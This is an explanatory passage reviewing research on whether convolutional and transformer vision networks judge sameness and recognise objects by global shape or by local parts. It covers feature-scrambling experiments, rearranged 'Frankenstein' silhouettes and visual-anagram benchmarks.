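Squiggles and characters probably have an advantage because they lack colour and texture, which can let a network judge sameness without comparing shapes. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this in the transformer with pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape. After training on coloured shapes, where "same" objects matched in all three respects, the transformer classified 89% of these pairs as "same". After training on grey silhouettes, it classified only 2% of them as "same". Both versions scored about 100% on the kind of objects they had trained on.

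In all four sets, "same" objects were exact copies, so a network could have compared tiny patches instead of whole objects. To test this, the researchers rendered pairs of 3D objects on a table, rotated at random so that no two objects matched pixel for pixel. The CLIP transformers scored 80% to 90% on these images without further training. The ResNets did not generalise consistently to them, so their earlier success may have come from comparing small patches.

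These results do not resolve the problem raised by the bent lines and arrows, because none of the four sets was designed to pair objects that have the same parts in different arrangements. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) addresses the dispute using meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it learns new ones more easily. According to the paper's title, convolutional networks can learn the relation this way.

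### Rearranging the parts of an object

If networks represent an object mainly by its parts, rearranging those parts should have little effect on how they classify it. Baker and colleagues concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) that networks trained to recognise objects encode short edges and some relations between them, but don't appear to represent global shape at all.

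Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, tested this with animal silhouettes, which have no texture. They disrupted the arrangement of each animal's parts but preserved its local features, in some cases by taking the silhouette apart and putting it back together wrongly. These "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not make them sensitive to the arrangement.

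If a network still recognises a bear whose parts are wrongly assembled, it doesn't rely on their correct arrangement in that case. But the arrangement may still be decodable, or may matter when the parts alone are ambiguous. This kind of result therefore doesn't support the claim that networks do not represent global shape at all.

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) asked whether networks can learn to use spatial arrangement. Shuffling pictures creates false edges, so they shuffled the activations inside the network instead.

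The researchers first trained a base network with small receptive fields, starting at 11 pixels wide, and froze it. They then trained a second network on the base network's final feature maps, which recorded where each small feature occurred. The second network could combine features from across the whole picture. They trained it with the features in their original places and, for comparison, with the places permuted the same way in every picture. A fixed permutation loses no information, but it separates neighbouring features, which a convolutional filter needs side by side.

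Most of the test used human sketches in 125 classes, photographs of animals in 50 classes, and ImageNet. Adding the second network greatly improved accuracy on sketches when receptive fields were small. Permuting the features during training reduced the improvement on sketches and removed it on the two photograph collections. A second network of similar depth that could not combine neighbouring positions gave only a slight improvement, so the extra layers alone did not explain the gain.

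The researchers also trained the second network normally and then shuffled the features at test time. This severely reduced performance on sketches but had little effect on the animal photographs. Swapping only neighbouring features reduced performance much less, which suggests that the wider arrangement of features mattered.

The network depended on arrangement much more for some ImageNet classes than for others. With 11-pixel features, some classes kept 91% of their original score after shuffling, while others kept 5%. The least affected classes included zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields, which have distinctive surfaces, and the most affected included water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts.

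The arrangements it used were still fairly small. Even on sketches, accuracy improved only a little when receptive fields were wider than 47 pixels, a patch covering about 4% of the picture. Farahat and colleagues suggest that features of intermediate size are the most useful for classification, because very small features, such as short curves, occur in many classes, while complete outlines are distinctive but vary too much within a class. They found no evidence that the networks captured the global shape of objects.

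These findings are consistent with Baker and Elder's if networks can learn spatial relations but do so only as far as the training task rewards it. Training a network to name animals in photographs does little to reward checking that the head is on the correct end. Elder also speculates that networks would need to train on a wider range of tasks than naming categories to match people's sensitivity to arrangement.

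In a test of whole shape, only the arrangement of the parts should predict the label. Visual anagrams come close to this. An image generator produces a set of pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another. A network that only added up evidence from the separate pieces would give both pictures the same label and get at least one wrong.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used such pictures to score 86 pretrained networks on their sensitivity to arrangement. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor preference for shape over texture fully explained the scores. Networks with higher scores also did better on other tasks that depend on shape, which suggests the score measures more than skill with one unusual kind of picture. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) still called it an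 open question whether any current architecture perceives whole shapes as people do.

Anagrams reduce the problem of local cues but don't remove it. The two pictures contain the same pieces joined differently, so a small patch across a join could still help identify the object. Training a BagNet on many anagrams of the same two objects and testing it on new anagrams of them would show how much information the joins contain.
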